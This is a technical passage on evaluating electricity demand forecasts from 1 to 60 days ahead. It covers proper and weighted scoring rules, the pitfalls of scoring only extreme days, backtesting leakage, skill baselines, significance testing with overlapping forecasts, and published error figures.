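If a forecast's stated 0.99 quantile is really the 0.98 quantile, demand exceeds it on 7.3 days a year on average, twice as often as intended. An operator who rejects any forecast with eight or more such days in a year would reject a correct forecast about 3% of the time, but this one only about 45% of the time. To reject the bad forecast 90% of the time, with a 5% risk of rejecting a correct one, the operator would need a little over three years of data. Detecting a doubled risk at the 0.999 quantile with the same reliability would take more than 30 years of data.

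Real days are not independent, so the yearly count of days above the 0.99 quantile varies even more. If hot spells made these days come in pairs, the standard deviation of the count would rise from 1.9 to 2.7. Operators can pool several zones or nearby lead times to get more cases, but the same heat wave affects all of them. Passing a one-year test is therefore almost no evidence that a model's 0.99 quantile is well calibrated.

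### Percentage and squared errors

Many operators and many studies of demand models still judge forecasts by percentage errors. Error measures like these score a single value, and the best value depends on the measure. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the mean of the distribution minimizes the expected squared error and the median minimizes the expected absolute error. If storms have a 40% chance of holding the peak down to 37,000 MW, and it will otherwise be 41,000 MW, the best forecast is 39,400 MW under the squared error and 41,000 MW under the absolute error.

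The absolute percentage error of a forecast x is |y − x|/y, where y is the outcome. Dividing by the outcome gives low outcomes more weight. If y has density f, the best forecast is therefore the median of the density proportional to f(y)/y, which is lower than the median of f. Suppose a feeder's peak is equally likely to be 20, 40 or 60 kW. A forecast of 40 kW, the median, has errors of 100%, 0% and 33%, or 44% on average. A forecast of 20 kW, the lowest possible peak, has errors of 0%, 50% and 67%, or only 39% on average.

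The effect is small for a large grid. In the invented system, the forecast that minimizes the expected percentage error is about 15 MW below the median one day ahead and about 110 MW below it 30 days ahead. Percentage error summarizes the quality of national forecasts reasonably well but is a poor measure for feeders.

Gneiting also simulated an extreme case, a very volatile quantity loosely modelled on an asset price. A "statistician" who knew the process forecast the true mean each day, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The pessimist's average percentage error was 18 times lower than the statistician's, and its average absolute error was also slightly lower.

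None of these errors is suitable for evaluating a quantile forecast. In the shared example, the correct 0.9 quantile, 41,000 MW, has an average absolute error of 1,073 MW, against 622 MW for the median, so it looks like a worse forecast even though it is what the operator asked for. Gneiting gives the general form of a score that suits quantiles, which is the pinball loss applied to g(x) and g(y) instead of x and y, for any increasing function g. An operator who wants a percentage-like score for a quantile can therefore apply the pinball loss to the logarithm of demand.

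### Scoring only the extreme days

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir et al., 2015) shows why it is a bad idea to choose a forecaster by asking who predicted a record peak. In the paper's simulation, each outcome is the sum of a signal and some noise, with a total standard deviation of 1. A perfect forecaster knows the signal and the spread of the noise. A second forecaster uses climatology. An "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. On a grid where daily peaks have a standard deviation of 2,000 MW, that would be an upward bias of 5,000 MW.

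| Forecast | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Climatology | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

When forecasts are scored only on the highest 5% of outcomes, a forecaster who consistently predicts too high scores best. Those outcomes are extreme partly because the noise happened to be large and positive, which nobody could have predicted. The same effect of selecting the highest outcomes made ordinary regression under-forecast annual peaks in the Brattle Group's study.

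If a score multiplies each day's result by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, the best-scoring forecast density is proportional to w(y)g(y) rather than equal to the true density g(y). Counting only days with peaks above 41,000 MW sets the weight to zero for all lower peaks. A forecaster then scores best by stating that the peak is certain to exceed 41,000 MW, even when the true chance is 10%. The problem is greatest when peaks are hard to predict, so it gets worse as the lead time grows.

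One remedy is to select days by something known beforehand and shared by all the forecasters, such as a forecast temperature above 33 °C. Lerch and colleagues do not object to grouping cases by the forecast. But if each model's own forecast determined the days on which it was scored, the models would be scored on different days. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) warns against restricting a comparison either to days when extremes were forecast or to days when they occurred.

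The other remedy is to keep all the days and weight the levels of demand. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The weight now depends on x, which ranges over all possible peaks, not on the actual peak y. If w(x) is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the score measures only the part of the forecast distribution above the threshold, but it does so every day.

Suppose the peak is 42,000 MW on one day in ten and 40,000 MW otherwise, and the threshold is 41,000 MW. An honest forecaster states those probabilities every day and scores 810 on the high days and 10 on the others, for an average of 90. A forecaster who always predicts 42,000 MW scores 0 on the high days but 1,000 on the others, for an average of 900. The score penalizes false alarms, so exaggerating the peak no longer improves a forecaster's average.

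Weighting discards information. In the table, the weighted score barely separates the perfect forecast from climatology. Lerch and colleagues also simulated statistical tests between a normal and a heavy-tailed forecast. With a threshold far out in the tail, tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score found the correct forecast much more often than tests based on weighted scores. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) responds that weighted scores are useful when only one region matters, since a forecast can be good there and poor elsewhere. This applies to an operator deciding on reserves, because an error in the 0.1 quantile does not affect the decision. Reporting both kinds of score is sensible.

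Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the remedy to single-value (point) forecasts, but the 2021 paper on them has since provided suitable weighted scores. Selecting cases by their outcome also distorts calibration checks, and *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) provides weighted versions of these checks.

### How the 2026 tests select high demand

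Several tests from 2026 score periods of high demand separately. All of them pick those periods from what actually happened:

- Chattopadhyay and colleagues count a half-hour as high demand if actual demand is at least 80% of the 99th percentile of the previous 14 days.
- Kaas and colleagues count a quarter-hour as a peak if the actual load, averaged over an hour, exceeds 40% of the feeder's maximum.
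- Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PeakFocus*, use software that finds local maxima in the actual load. They score the size of a peak only if the model also placed it within an hour of the right time.
- *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) sets apart extreme days with a threshold of three standard deviations and uses them as a separate test set.

The researchers have good operational reasons for looking at these periods. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that ordinary conditions dominate an average error, while errors at high demand can lead to congestion and voltage problems on local networks. Kaas and colleagues add that network companies size cables and fuses for peak loads, and that managers find the usual error measures hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues say that operators use the timing of a peak to decide when to bring reserves online, and its size to decide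 how much to bring. These reasons justify giving high demand more weight, which a weighted proper score would do without selecting periods by outcome.

The selection matters most for Chattopadhyay and colleagues' results. They chose a quantile above the median as Chronos-2's forecast, partly because it lowered the error at high demand. Of the other models, only Chronos-Bolt had such an adjustment. On feeders, Chronos-2 had a lower error than a seven-day average at high demand (0.138 against 0.199) but a higher error the rest of the time (0.091 against 0.082). Raising every forecast would produce the same pattern, so the feeder result doesn't show how much of the gain is skill. The evidence of skill is stronger for postcode areas, where Chronos-2 had the lower error both at high demand (0.039 against 0.059) and otherwise (0.043 against 0.054).

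Selecting only high outcomes also distorts coverage. In Kaas and colleagues' test, Chronos-2's 90% intervals contained 90% of all outcomes but only 79% of those at consumption peaks, which is compatible with good calibration. The peaks made up about 16% of all quarter-hours, and 5% of all outcomes should be above the interval. If a perfectly calibrated model gave the same interval every time, all of the outcomes above it would be peaks, and coverage at the peaks would be only 68%. If a calibrated model anticipated some of the peaks, coverage there would be between 68% and 90%.

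Kaas and colleagues recognise that their selection does not penalise false peaks, so they also count how often forecast and actual load both exceed the threshold at the same time. Precision is the share of forecast peaks that occurred, and low precision means paying for unnecessary control measures. Recall is the share of actual peaks that the model forecast, and low recall means a risk of overload. Chronos-2's median forecast had a precision of 79% and a recall of 72%. Using its 0.95 quantile instead raised recall to 98% but lowered precision to 38%.

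Combining precision and recall in one number works less well. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, is not a proper score. Among the 0.95 quantiles for consumption peaks, Chronos-Bolt's had the best F1 score, at 0.67 against 0.55 for Chronos-2. But Chronos-Bolt's intervals were far too narrow, so its nominal 0.95 quantile was a much lower one, which happened to balance precision and recall better.

The rule used by Yu and colleagues also makes models hard to compare, because it scores each one on a different set of peaks. In forecasts of the next 14 days on a public dataset of consumer demand, PeakFocus found 72% of the peaks and had a squared error of 0.97 for their size, in standardised units. Another model, STID, had an error of 0.58 but found only 37% of the peaks, and those may have been the easy ones. On data from a regional grid, PeakFocus was best at both finding peaks and estimating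 their size, so the conclusion there doesn't depend on the rule.

If daily demand were normally distributed, eight years of data would contain only about eight days more than three standard deviations from the mean, too few to rank similar models with any confidence.

### Scores based on the cost of decisions

The most direct way to judge a forecast is to use it to make decisions and add up the cost. In the simple commitment problem, that cost is proportional to the pinball loss at the quantile level set by the cost ratio. More generally, if the operator chooses the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast, the cost is a proper score, which means a forecaster cannot lower the average cost by misstating the distribution.

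Costs can reverse a ranking. For the three forecasts in the shared example, the average cost in the peak hour is:

| Forecast | Shortage $2,000, excess $20 per MW | Shortage $180, excess $20 per MW |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | $113,000 | $35,000 |
| Correct | $42,000 | $27,000 |
| Too wide | $73,000 | $40,000 |

Of the two poor forecasts, the wide one is better if shortages are very expensive, but the narrow one is better if a shortage costs only nine times as much as an excess. The narrow forecast also has the better CRPS, so an operator who faces very expensive shortages and relies on the CRPS would choose the wrong forecast.

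Cost-based tests can also reveal faults that hourly scores miss. Nikseresht (2026), in *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling*, observes that researchers increasingly judge forecasts by the cost of the decisions they support. The paper schedules reserves for pumped-storage plants, which have to absorb the day's accumulated forecast error. If each hour's error has a standard deviation of 600 MW, the standard deviation of the 24-hour total is about 2,900 MWh when the hourly errors are independent and 14,400 MWh when they are perfectly correlated, but the hourly scores are the same in both cases.

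In Nikseresht's test, reserves based on the joint distribution of the hourly errors breached the storage limit on 4.1% of days in New England and 8.5% in the Mid-Atlantic region. When the schedule ignored the correlations between those errors, the rates were 36.7% and 57.5%. The forecasts used observed temperatures, so breaches would probably be more common in practice. Judging a reserve by its breach rate also requires knowing its size or cost, because holding a larger reserve reduces breaches.

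This realism makes the results less general. A cost measured on one system depends on its plants, fuel prices and reserve rules, and may not apply to a neighbouring system or even to the same system five years later. A generous fixed reserve can also hide the difference between a good forecast and a bad one, as in the South African schedule with its 15% margin. The results are noisy too. When a shortage costs 99 times as much as an excess, a few days a year account for much of the total cost, which makes it hard to estimate, just as a 0.99 quantile is hard to test.

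A compromise is to average the pinball loss over only the levels that matter for the decision. The CRPS weights every level equally, including those below 0.5, which are relevant only if excess capacity costs more than a shortage. Levels from 0.9 to 0.999 correspond to shortages that cost between 9 and 999 times as much as an excess, a range that covers most estimates a grid operator might defend. Because the loss is much smaller at the highest levels, the average should give them extra weight. It remains a proper score as long as the weights are fixed in advance.

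## Testing forecasts from 1 to 60 days ahead

Scores are meaningful only for forecasts that someone could have issued at the time. To test a new model, the forecaster has to recreate such forecasts from past data, and can easily include information that nobody had when the forecast would have been issued. This makes the errors look too small, especially at long lead times.

### A rolling test, step by step

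A rolling test repeats the forecaster's routine over a past period:

1. Choose the start dates, which are the days on which the model will issue forecasts.
2. On the first start date, fit the model to the data that the forecaster had by then.
3. Forecast the quantiles of the peak for each of the next 60 days.
4. Move to the next start date and forecast again with the newer data.
5. Refit the model on a schedule chosen in advance, such as the first day of each month.
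6. Compare each forecast with the actual peak, and average the scores separately for each lead time.

Start dates a week apart save computing time, but each lead time then always falls on the same weekday. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) tested 24 methods for forecasting the daily electricity use of 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq, up to 30 days ahead from 48 weekly start dates. Every seventh lead time fell on a Friday, when these homes use about 6% more electricity than average, so the scores at those lead times show only how well the methods predict Fridays. Start dates eight days apart would avoid this, because they move through all the weekdays.

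A forecaster who predicts each of the next 60 daily peaks, every day for a year, makes 21,900 forecasts of only 424 different peaks. Of those peaks, 306 have a forecast at every lead time. If the forecasts start each day from January to December, a cold spell in the first January affects the day-1 score but not the day-60 score. To compare lead times fairly, the forecaster should score the same target days at each one.

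Inputs other than the weather can also give a model the benefit of hindsight. Zimmermann and Ziel built a version of their model that was given the dates of the pandemic lockdowns in advance. Its average error was 4% lower in France and 1% lower in Germany than without them. They called it an "oracle" and left it out of their other comparisons, because no forecaster could have had those dates.

### Testing with observed weather

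The most serious leak is giving the model the weather that actually occurred. The test then measures only the demand model's errors. In the invented system, those errors have a standard deviation of 600 MW at every lead time, so the test would show no loss of accuracy between day 1 and day 30. The last column below shows how often the peak would exceed a "0.9 quantile" based on this test.

| Lead time | Error with observed weather | Error with forecast weather | Chance of exceeding the "0.9 quantile" |
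|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 600 MW | 780 MW | 16% |
| 7 days | 600 MW | 1,390 MW | 29% |
| 30 days | 600 MW | 2,090 MW | 36% |

National Grid, which used to run Britain's electricity system, measured how weather forecast errors affect its demand forecasts by running its demand models twice, once with forecast weather and once with observed weather. According to its *Review of Met Office Weather Forecast Accuracy*, the two results for the evening peak differed by an average of 329 MW one day ahead, 367 MW two days ahead and 786 MW seven days ahead.

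Much of the seven-day difference was bias, since the errors averaged 616 MW in one direction. The temperature forecasts for the early evening were more than 1 °C too low on average. A forecaster with an archive of old weather forecasts could have corrected much of this bias, but would not have found it by testing with observed weather.

Errors in weather forecasts also affect forecasts of the output from solar panels and small wind farms on local networks, which lowers the demand that the national operator sees. National Grid put the average error in its 1 p.m. solar forecasts at 548 MW one day ahead and 928 MW seven days ahead. For wind, the errors were 407 and 856 MW. It estimated the combined effect of all weather errors at around 1,000 MW one day ahead, during daylight in summer, and 1,500 to 2,000 MW seven days ahead.

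Testing a model with observed temperatures understates its forecast error by an amount that depends on the model's other errors. In Baviera and Azzone's New England test, the error more than tripled when simulated temperatures replaced the observed ones. Zimmermann and Ziel cite an Italian study in which observed temperatures improved accuracy by only 10 to 20%, and report similar gains for their own model. Their forecasts ran up to a year ahead, so changes in the level of demand probably caused more of the error.

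Even weather data labelled as observed needs checking. In the Erbil test, supplying the recorded weather for the forecast days did not improve any model. But on 68% of dates, at least one temperature value was exactly the same as on two or more other dates. These dates formed three blocks of about a year each, and the last block covered almost the whole test period. Neupane suspects that much of the record repeats one year's weather, and considers it unresolved whether weather data helps forecast demand for these homes.

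### The weather archive a test needs

For each start date, the forecaster needs the weather forecast that was available that day. The archive should include every ensemble member and lead time, with temperature, humidity, cloud and wind at several times of day. It should also record when each forecast was issued, because a forecast that arrived at noon can't be used for a decision made at 11 a.m. TNEI's *Day-ahead probabilistic forecasting of GB national net demand* is a worked example for Britain in which the decision is made at 11 a.m. and the code selects the weather forecast from midnight.

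Old forecasts also come from older weather models. De Vilmarest weighted three weather forecasts for France using only data from 2021 and 2022, because the forecasts had changed over time and the earliest ones were no longer representative. Weather centres partly solve this problem by running a recent model on past dates to produce reforecasts. These usually have fewer ensemble members than live forecasts, so the forecaster has to allow for the difference when estimating the spread.

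From about day 43, the weather input is a set of past years. The test must leave the target year out of this set, because otherwise one scenario in a set of 15 would be the weather that actually occurred.

### Why one average over 60 days misleads

Days 15 to 60 make up 46 of the 60 lead times and have the largest errors. Suppose the invented system's forecasts have an average CRPS (a score for the whole forecast distribution) of 500 MW on days 1 to 3, 900 MW on days 4 to 14 and 1,180 MW on days 15 to 60. The average over all 60 days is 1,095 MW, and days 15 to 60 account for 83% of it.

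Halving the error on days 1 to 3 would reduce the overall average to 1,082 MW. Cutting the error on days 15 to 60 by 2% would reduce it to 1,077 MW. An operator who chose a model by this average would prefer the second improvement, even though the first would matter far more for tomorrow's unit commitment.

Zimmermann and Ziel's results show the same effect. One part of their model corrects the forecast using its most recent errors. Removing it raised the average error over 52 weeks by only 0.6% in France and 0.7% in Germany, but over the first two or three weeks the correction improved the forecasts by about 10% in both countries.

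### Skill and the choice of baseline

Skill measures how much a model improves on a simple alternative, called the baseline:

skill = 1 − (model's score / baseline's score).

A skill of 0.2, or 20%, means that the model's average loss is a fifth lower than the baseline's. Zero means no improvement, and a negative value means the baseline is better. The forecaster should average both losses over the same days before dividing.

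A forecast with a larger error can have greater skill. In this example, the day-1 baseline is the operator's forecast, with an assumed CRPS of 480 MW. The other two rows use seasonal climatology as the baseline.

| Lead time | Model's CRPS | Baseline's CRPS | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 440 MW | 480 MW | 8% |
| 7 days | 780 MW | 1,180 MW | 34% |
| 30 days | 1,180 MW | 1,180 MW | 0% |

The day-7 forecast has a much larger error than the day-1 forecast but also a much higher skill, because its skill is measured against climatology, which is easier to beat than a good operator's forecast. The day-1 forecast would have a skill of 63% against climatology, so a skill figure means little without its baseline.

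The best simple baseline changes with the lead time. Take the earlier example in which departures from the normal peak have a standard deviation of 2,000 MW and a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next. If the correlation between today and the target day is r, a forecast that repeats today's departure has an error of

2,000 × √(2(1 − r)) MW.

Repeating today's departure from climatology gives an error of 1,260 MW on day 1 and 2,830 MW on day 30. Climatology has an error of 2,000 MW at every lead time, so it is the better baseline from day 4, when the correlation r between today's departure and the target day's falls below 0.5. If repeating today's departure were the baseline on day 30, a model that only reproduced climatology would appear to have a skill of 29%.

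Reasonable baselines for the three ranges are:

- **Days 1 to 3:** the latest peak adjusted for the weekday, the peak on the same weekday last week, and the operator's own forecast.
- **Days 4 to 14:** the operator's forecast where one exists, and seasonal climatology adjusted to the current level of demand.
- **Days 15 to 60:** the same adjusted climatology.

A model should have to beat the best available baseline. Zimmermann and Ziel's model had an average error of 16.8 GW, summed over 24 countries. Repeating the last week of data for a whole year gave an error of 40.7 GW, and repeating the previous year gave 20.5 GW. The model's skill is therefore 59% against the first baseline and 18% against the second.

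If the score evaluates distributions, the baseline also needs one. A forecaster can make it by adding the baseline's past errors at the same lead time to its point forecast. Without this step, and assuming normal errors, a new model with the same median as the operator's forecast would have a skill of 29% just because it includes the right spread.

### Comparing two models when forecasts overlap

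Two 60-day forecasts issued on consecutive days share 59 target days, so an unexpected heat wave can make both wrong on the same days. Even if the model issues a forecast every day, a year contains only about six non-overlapping 60-day windows.

Six windows are very few for comparing two models. If the models are equally good, there is about a 3% chance that one of them wins all six and a 22% chance that one wins at least five. If we count only wins, a model would have to win all six to provide convincing evidence of a difference. Considering the size of each win helps, but it can't replace more years of data.

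The Diebold-Mariano test uses the daily differences between two models' losses at one lead time. It divides the average difference by its standard error:

statistic = average difference / √(V/n),

where n is the number of days. If the differences were independent, V would be their variance. For forecasts k days ahead, errors up to k − 1 days apart can be correlated even if the model is ideal, because one surprise can affect all of them. The test therefore uses

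V = c₀ + 2(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ₋₁),

where c₀ is the variance and cⱼ is the covariance between differences j days apart.

Suppose model A's loss 30 days ahead averages 30 MW less than model B's over 365 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 200 MW. If the days were independent, the statistic would be 2.9, above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the differences instead have a correlation of 0.8 one day apart, 0.64 two days apart, and so on by the same factor, V is nine times as large and the statistic is only 0.96. The year then gives about as much information about the average difference as 41 independent days.

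At day 60, the formula needs 59 covariances, and a single year is too short to estimate them well. The estimate of V can even be negative. Statisticians often give the more distant covariances less weight, which keeps the estimate from being negative but can still leave it too small.

Block resampling avoids estimating the covariances one by one:

1. Calculate the difference between the two models' losses for each day of the test.
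2. Divide the days into blocks of, say, 60 consecutive days.
3. Draw blocks at random, allowing repeats, until they fill a period as long as the original test.
4. Calculate the average difference in this artificial period.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is an approximate range for the true difference.

If the range excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Keeping neighbouring days together in blocks preserves the effect of a heat wave on them. To compare averages over several lead times, the forecaster should keep all the lead times for a day in the same block. One year of data gives only six blocks, so the range will be unreliable; five years would give about 30.

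Test windows that don't overlap can still be correlated, because a hot spell can continue from one window into the next. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* uses such windows and describes them as uncorrelated. Zimmermann and Ziel drew 100 start dates at random from about 1,460 because the forecasts overlapped. But each forecast covered a year and the whole test covered about five years, so there were still only about five windows that didn't overlap.

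In France, for example, their model was significantly better without its inputs for the level of demand, according to the Diebold-Mariano test. But most of the difference came from forecasts that started in spring 2020, around the first lockdown. Many overlapping forecasts were wrong because of that single event, so the result is weak evidence about the next 60 ordinary days. In Germany, the same inputs improved the forecasts for the first two or three weeks by about 7%.

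Neupane instead treated each of the 38 homes as one observation. This is a reasonable way to test whether a result would hold for similar homes, but it can't show whether the result would hold in another year, because all the homes had the same weather over the same 359 days. Neupane also corrected for the number of comparisons, which also matters when models are compared at many lead times. If two models are equally good, testing them separately at 60 lead times with a 5% threshold will produce three "significant" differences on average.

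### Successive forecasts for the same day

By the time a day arrives, the operator has 60 forecasts of its peak. Each new forecast should differ from the last only because of new information, so nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change. If the expected peak tends to rise again after a rise, the model is reacting too slowly. If it tends to fall back, the model is overreacting.

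The size of the changes can be checked as well. If the invented system's forecasts seven days and one day ahead both make full use of their information, the change between them should have a standard deviation of

√(1,390² − 780²) = 1,150 MW.

Smaller changes can look reassuring to someone planning maintenance, but they would mean that the forecasts were ignoring useful news.

Unlike the expected peak, high quantiles should fall on average as the day approaches, because the distribution narrows. In the invented system, the 0.9 quantile falls by 1,700 MW from 30 days ahead to 1 day ahead, even if the median stays the same. An owner who was refused an outage a month ahead may therefore later find that there was room for it, even though the first forecast was well calibrated.

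Agreement between successive forecasts is weak evidence that they are right. National Grid's *Demand Forecasting* report for autumn 2017 gives the example of 10 November, when the forecasts made one and two days ahead agreed closely. Both assumed that low cloud would persist, though low winter cloud can also clear. The day was much brighter than expected, and solar output was about 2,000 MW above forecast. The errors were among the five largest of the period at every lead time examined.

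### The GEFCom2017 competition

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2017 (GEFCom2017) tested forecast distributions further ahead than most research does. About 100 teams entered its qualifying match, which required real-time forecasts of hourly demand in New England. The teams forecast nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, for eight local zones, for Massachusetts as a whole and for the entire region. The organisers scored the forecasts by pinball loss relative to a standard regression called the Vanilla benchmark.

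*Quantile Regression for Qualifying Match of GEFCom2017 Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (Ziel, 2018) describes the entry that came second in the open-data track and fourth in the restricted-data track. In the first task, teams forecast January demand using demand data that ended in November, so the target days were 32 to 62 days after the last observation.

Ziel's method has three main steps:

1. Take the logarithm of demand and remove a slow trend, which is the average over the past 52 weeks after allowing for the season, weekday and temperature.
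2. Fit a separate quantile regression to the remainder for each hour, quantile level and zone, using about ten years of data. The inputs are the weekday, a smooth curve over the year and a weekly pattern that changes with the season.
3. Add the quantiles of the trend's likely change to those of the remainder, and convert the result back to MW.

The quantile regressions use neither temperature nor public holidays. Ziel argues that at this range a temperature forecast adds little information beyond the time of year. Ziel also acknowledges that adding the quantiles of the trend and the remainder in step 3 is strictly correct only if the two always move together. This assumption made little difference here, because the range between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles was less than a tenth as wide for the trend as for the remainder.

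For New England as a whole, the average pinball losses were:

| Task | Ziel's model | Vanilla benchmark | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 358 MW | 403 MW | 11.0% |
| 2 and 3 | 369 MW | 402 MW | 8.1% |
| 4 and 5 | 347 MW | 352 MW | 1.4 to 1.5% |
| 6 | 180 MW | 203 MW | 11.2% |

The model beat the benchmark in 90% of the 60 combinations of task and zone. This is weaker evidence than 60 independent results would be, because the six tasks covered only four different months and the zones share much of their weather. The benchmark may also have been easy to beat. In Zimmermann and Ziel's later European test, three Vanilla models were less accurate than repeating the previous year's demand, although those models made single-value forecasts up to a year ahead.

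Second place among so many teams suggests that a simple seasonal model was hard to beat in 2017. It is weaker evidence that such a model still is, because subseasonal weather forecasts have improved since, and in the Milan study they produced better demand distributions than climatology. The match also scored hourly forecasts and no quantile above 0.9, so it doesn't show how well any team would have predicted the daily peak or its highest quantiles.

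### Published errors by lead time

Britain has the most detailed public figures for a national peak. The table shows National Grid's average absolute errors for the evening peak from 11 September to 3 December 2017. The solar and wind errors come from the company's previous *Demand Forecasting* report, for summer 2017.

| Lead time | Evening peak, autumn | Solar output, summer | Wind speed, summer |
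|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 624 MW | 376 MW | 0.83 m/s |
| 2 days | 732 MW | 471 MW | 1.01 m/s |
| 4 days | 825 MW | 638 MW | 1.54 m/s |
| 7 days | 1,189 MW | 848 MW | 1.92 m/s |
| 9 days | 1,551 MW | 857 MW | 1.94 m/s |
| 11 days | 1,439 MW | 859 MW | 1.99 m/s |
| 13 days | 1,229 MW | 859 MW | 1.96 m/s |

The solar and wind errors stop growing after about a week, when those forecasts had little skill left. The error for the evening peak grows until day 9. It is lower by day 13, probably by chance, since the period had only 84 days. Beyond 14 days, National Grid used seasonal average weather. The peak demand forecast it made about a year earlier had an average error of 1,800 MW in the same autumn, not much more than the error at nine days.

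These figures also reflect a difference in how demand was defined. Some large customers cut their use at winter peaks to avoid network charges. National Grid had to forecast demand without those cuts, but the cuts lowered the measured demand, which increased the errors in November.

The British figures are now mostly of historical interest because the present operator, NESO, introduced a new national demand model in February 2025. NESO's published error record, *Day Ahead Half Hourly Demand Forecast Performance*, starts in April 2021 but covers only forecasts made one day ahead. ERCOT forecasts Texas demand for the next 168 hours, but its charts of average error go no further than the day-ahead forecast.

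Recent studies cover more lead times but measure different things:

| Source | Quantity | Type of forecast | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Grid, 2017 | Evening peak, Britain | Single value | 1 to 13 days | Average error of 624 to 1,551 MW |
| De Vilmarest, 2026 | National load, France | Single value | 24 hours | Root-mean-square error of 961 MW in 2024 |
| Zimmermann and Ziel, 2024 | Hourly load, France | Single value | Up to 52 weeks | Average error of 3,761 MW |
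| *Bayesian Transformer*, 2026 | Hourly load, five grids | Quantiles | 24, 48 and 168 hours | 89.8 to 90.4% of outcomes in 90% intervals |
| Ziel, 2018 | Hourly load, New England | Quantiles | Second month ahead | Average pinball loss of 180 to 369 MW |
| Neupane, 2026 | Daily use of 38 homes | Single value and distribution | 1 to 30 days | Best methods' scaled error 20 to 25% below the seasonal baseline |

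The rows can't be joined into one curve of accuracy against lead time because their error measures differ. A root-mean-square error is larger than the average absolute error of the same forecasts, and a pinball loss is smaller. The two French figures also come from different years and models, so only part of the gap between them is due to lead time.

Neupane's test is the most useful for seeing whether model rankings change with lead time. The pretrained model Chronos-2 was significantly better than all 23 alternatives one day ahead. At one week, it was statistically tied with two other pretrained models and a combination of different methods. At 30 days, two such combinations did best. These results support choosing a model separately for each range, although the test used single homes, which lack the strong weather response of a national grid.

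No public study appears to score quantile forecasts of a power system's daily peak at every lead time from 1 to 60 days. Amara-Ouali and colleagues wrote in 2021 that little work had been done on probabilistic forecasts of peak demand. Several groups have since produced such forecasts, but mostly one day ahead or for local networks.

Researchers could already use public data to test forecasts for the first two weeks. NESO's *2-14 Days Ahead Demand Forecast* (2020) page includes a file of past forecasts, which they could turn into baseline distributions by adding past errors at each lead time. NESO may later supply distributions itself, since it reports support, in responses to the strategy it released in March 2026, for publishing probabilistic forecasts. For days 15 to 60, researchers would have to build the forecasts themselves from archived subseasonal weather data and several years of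 demand data.
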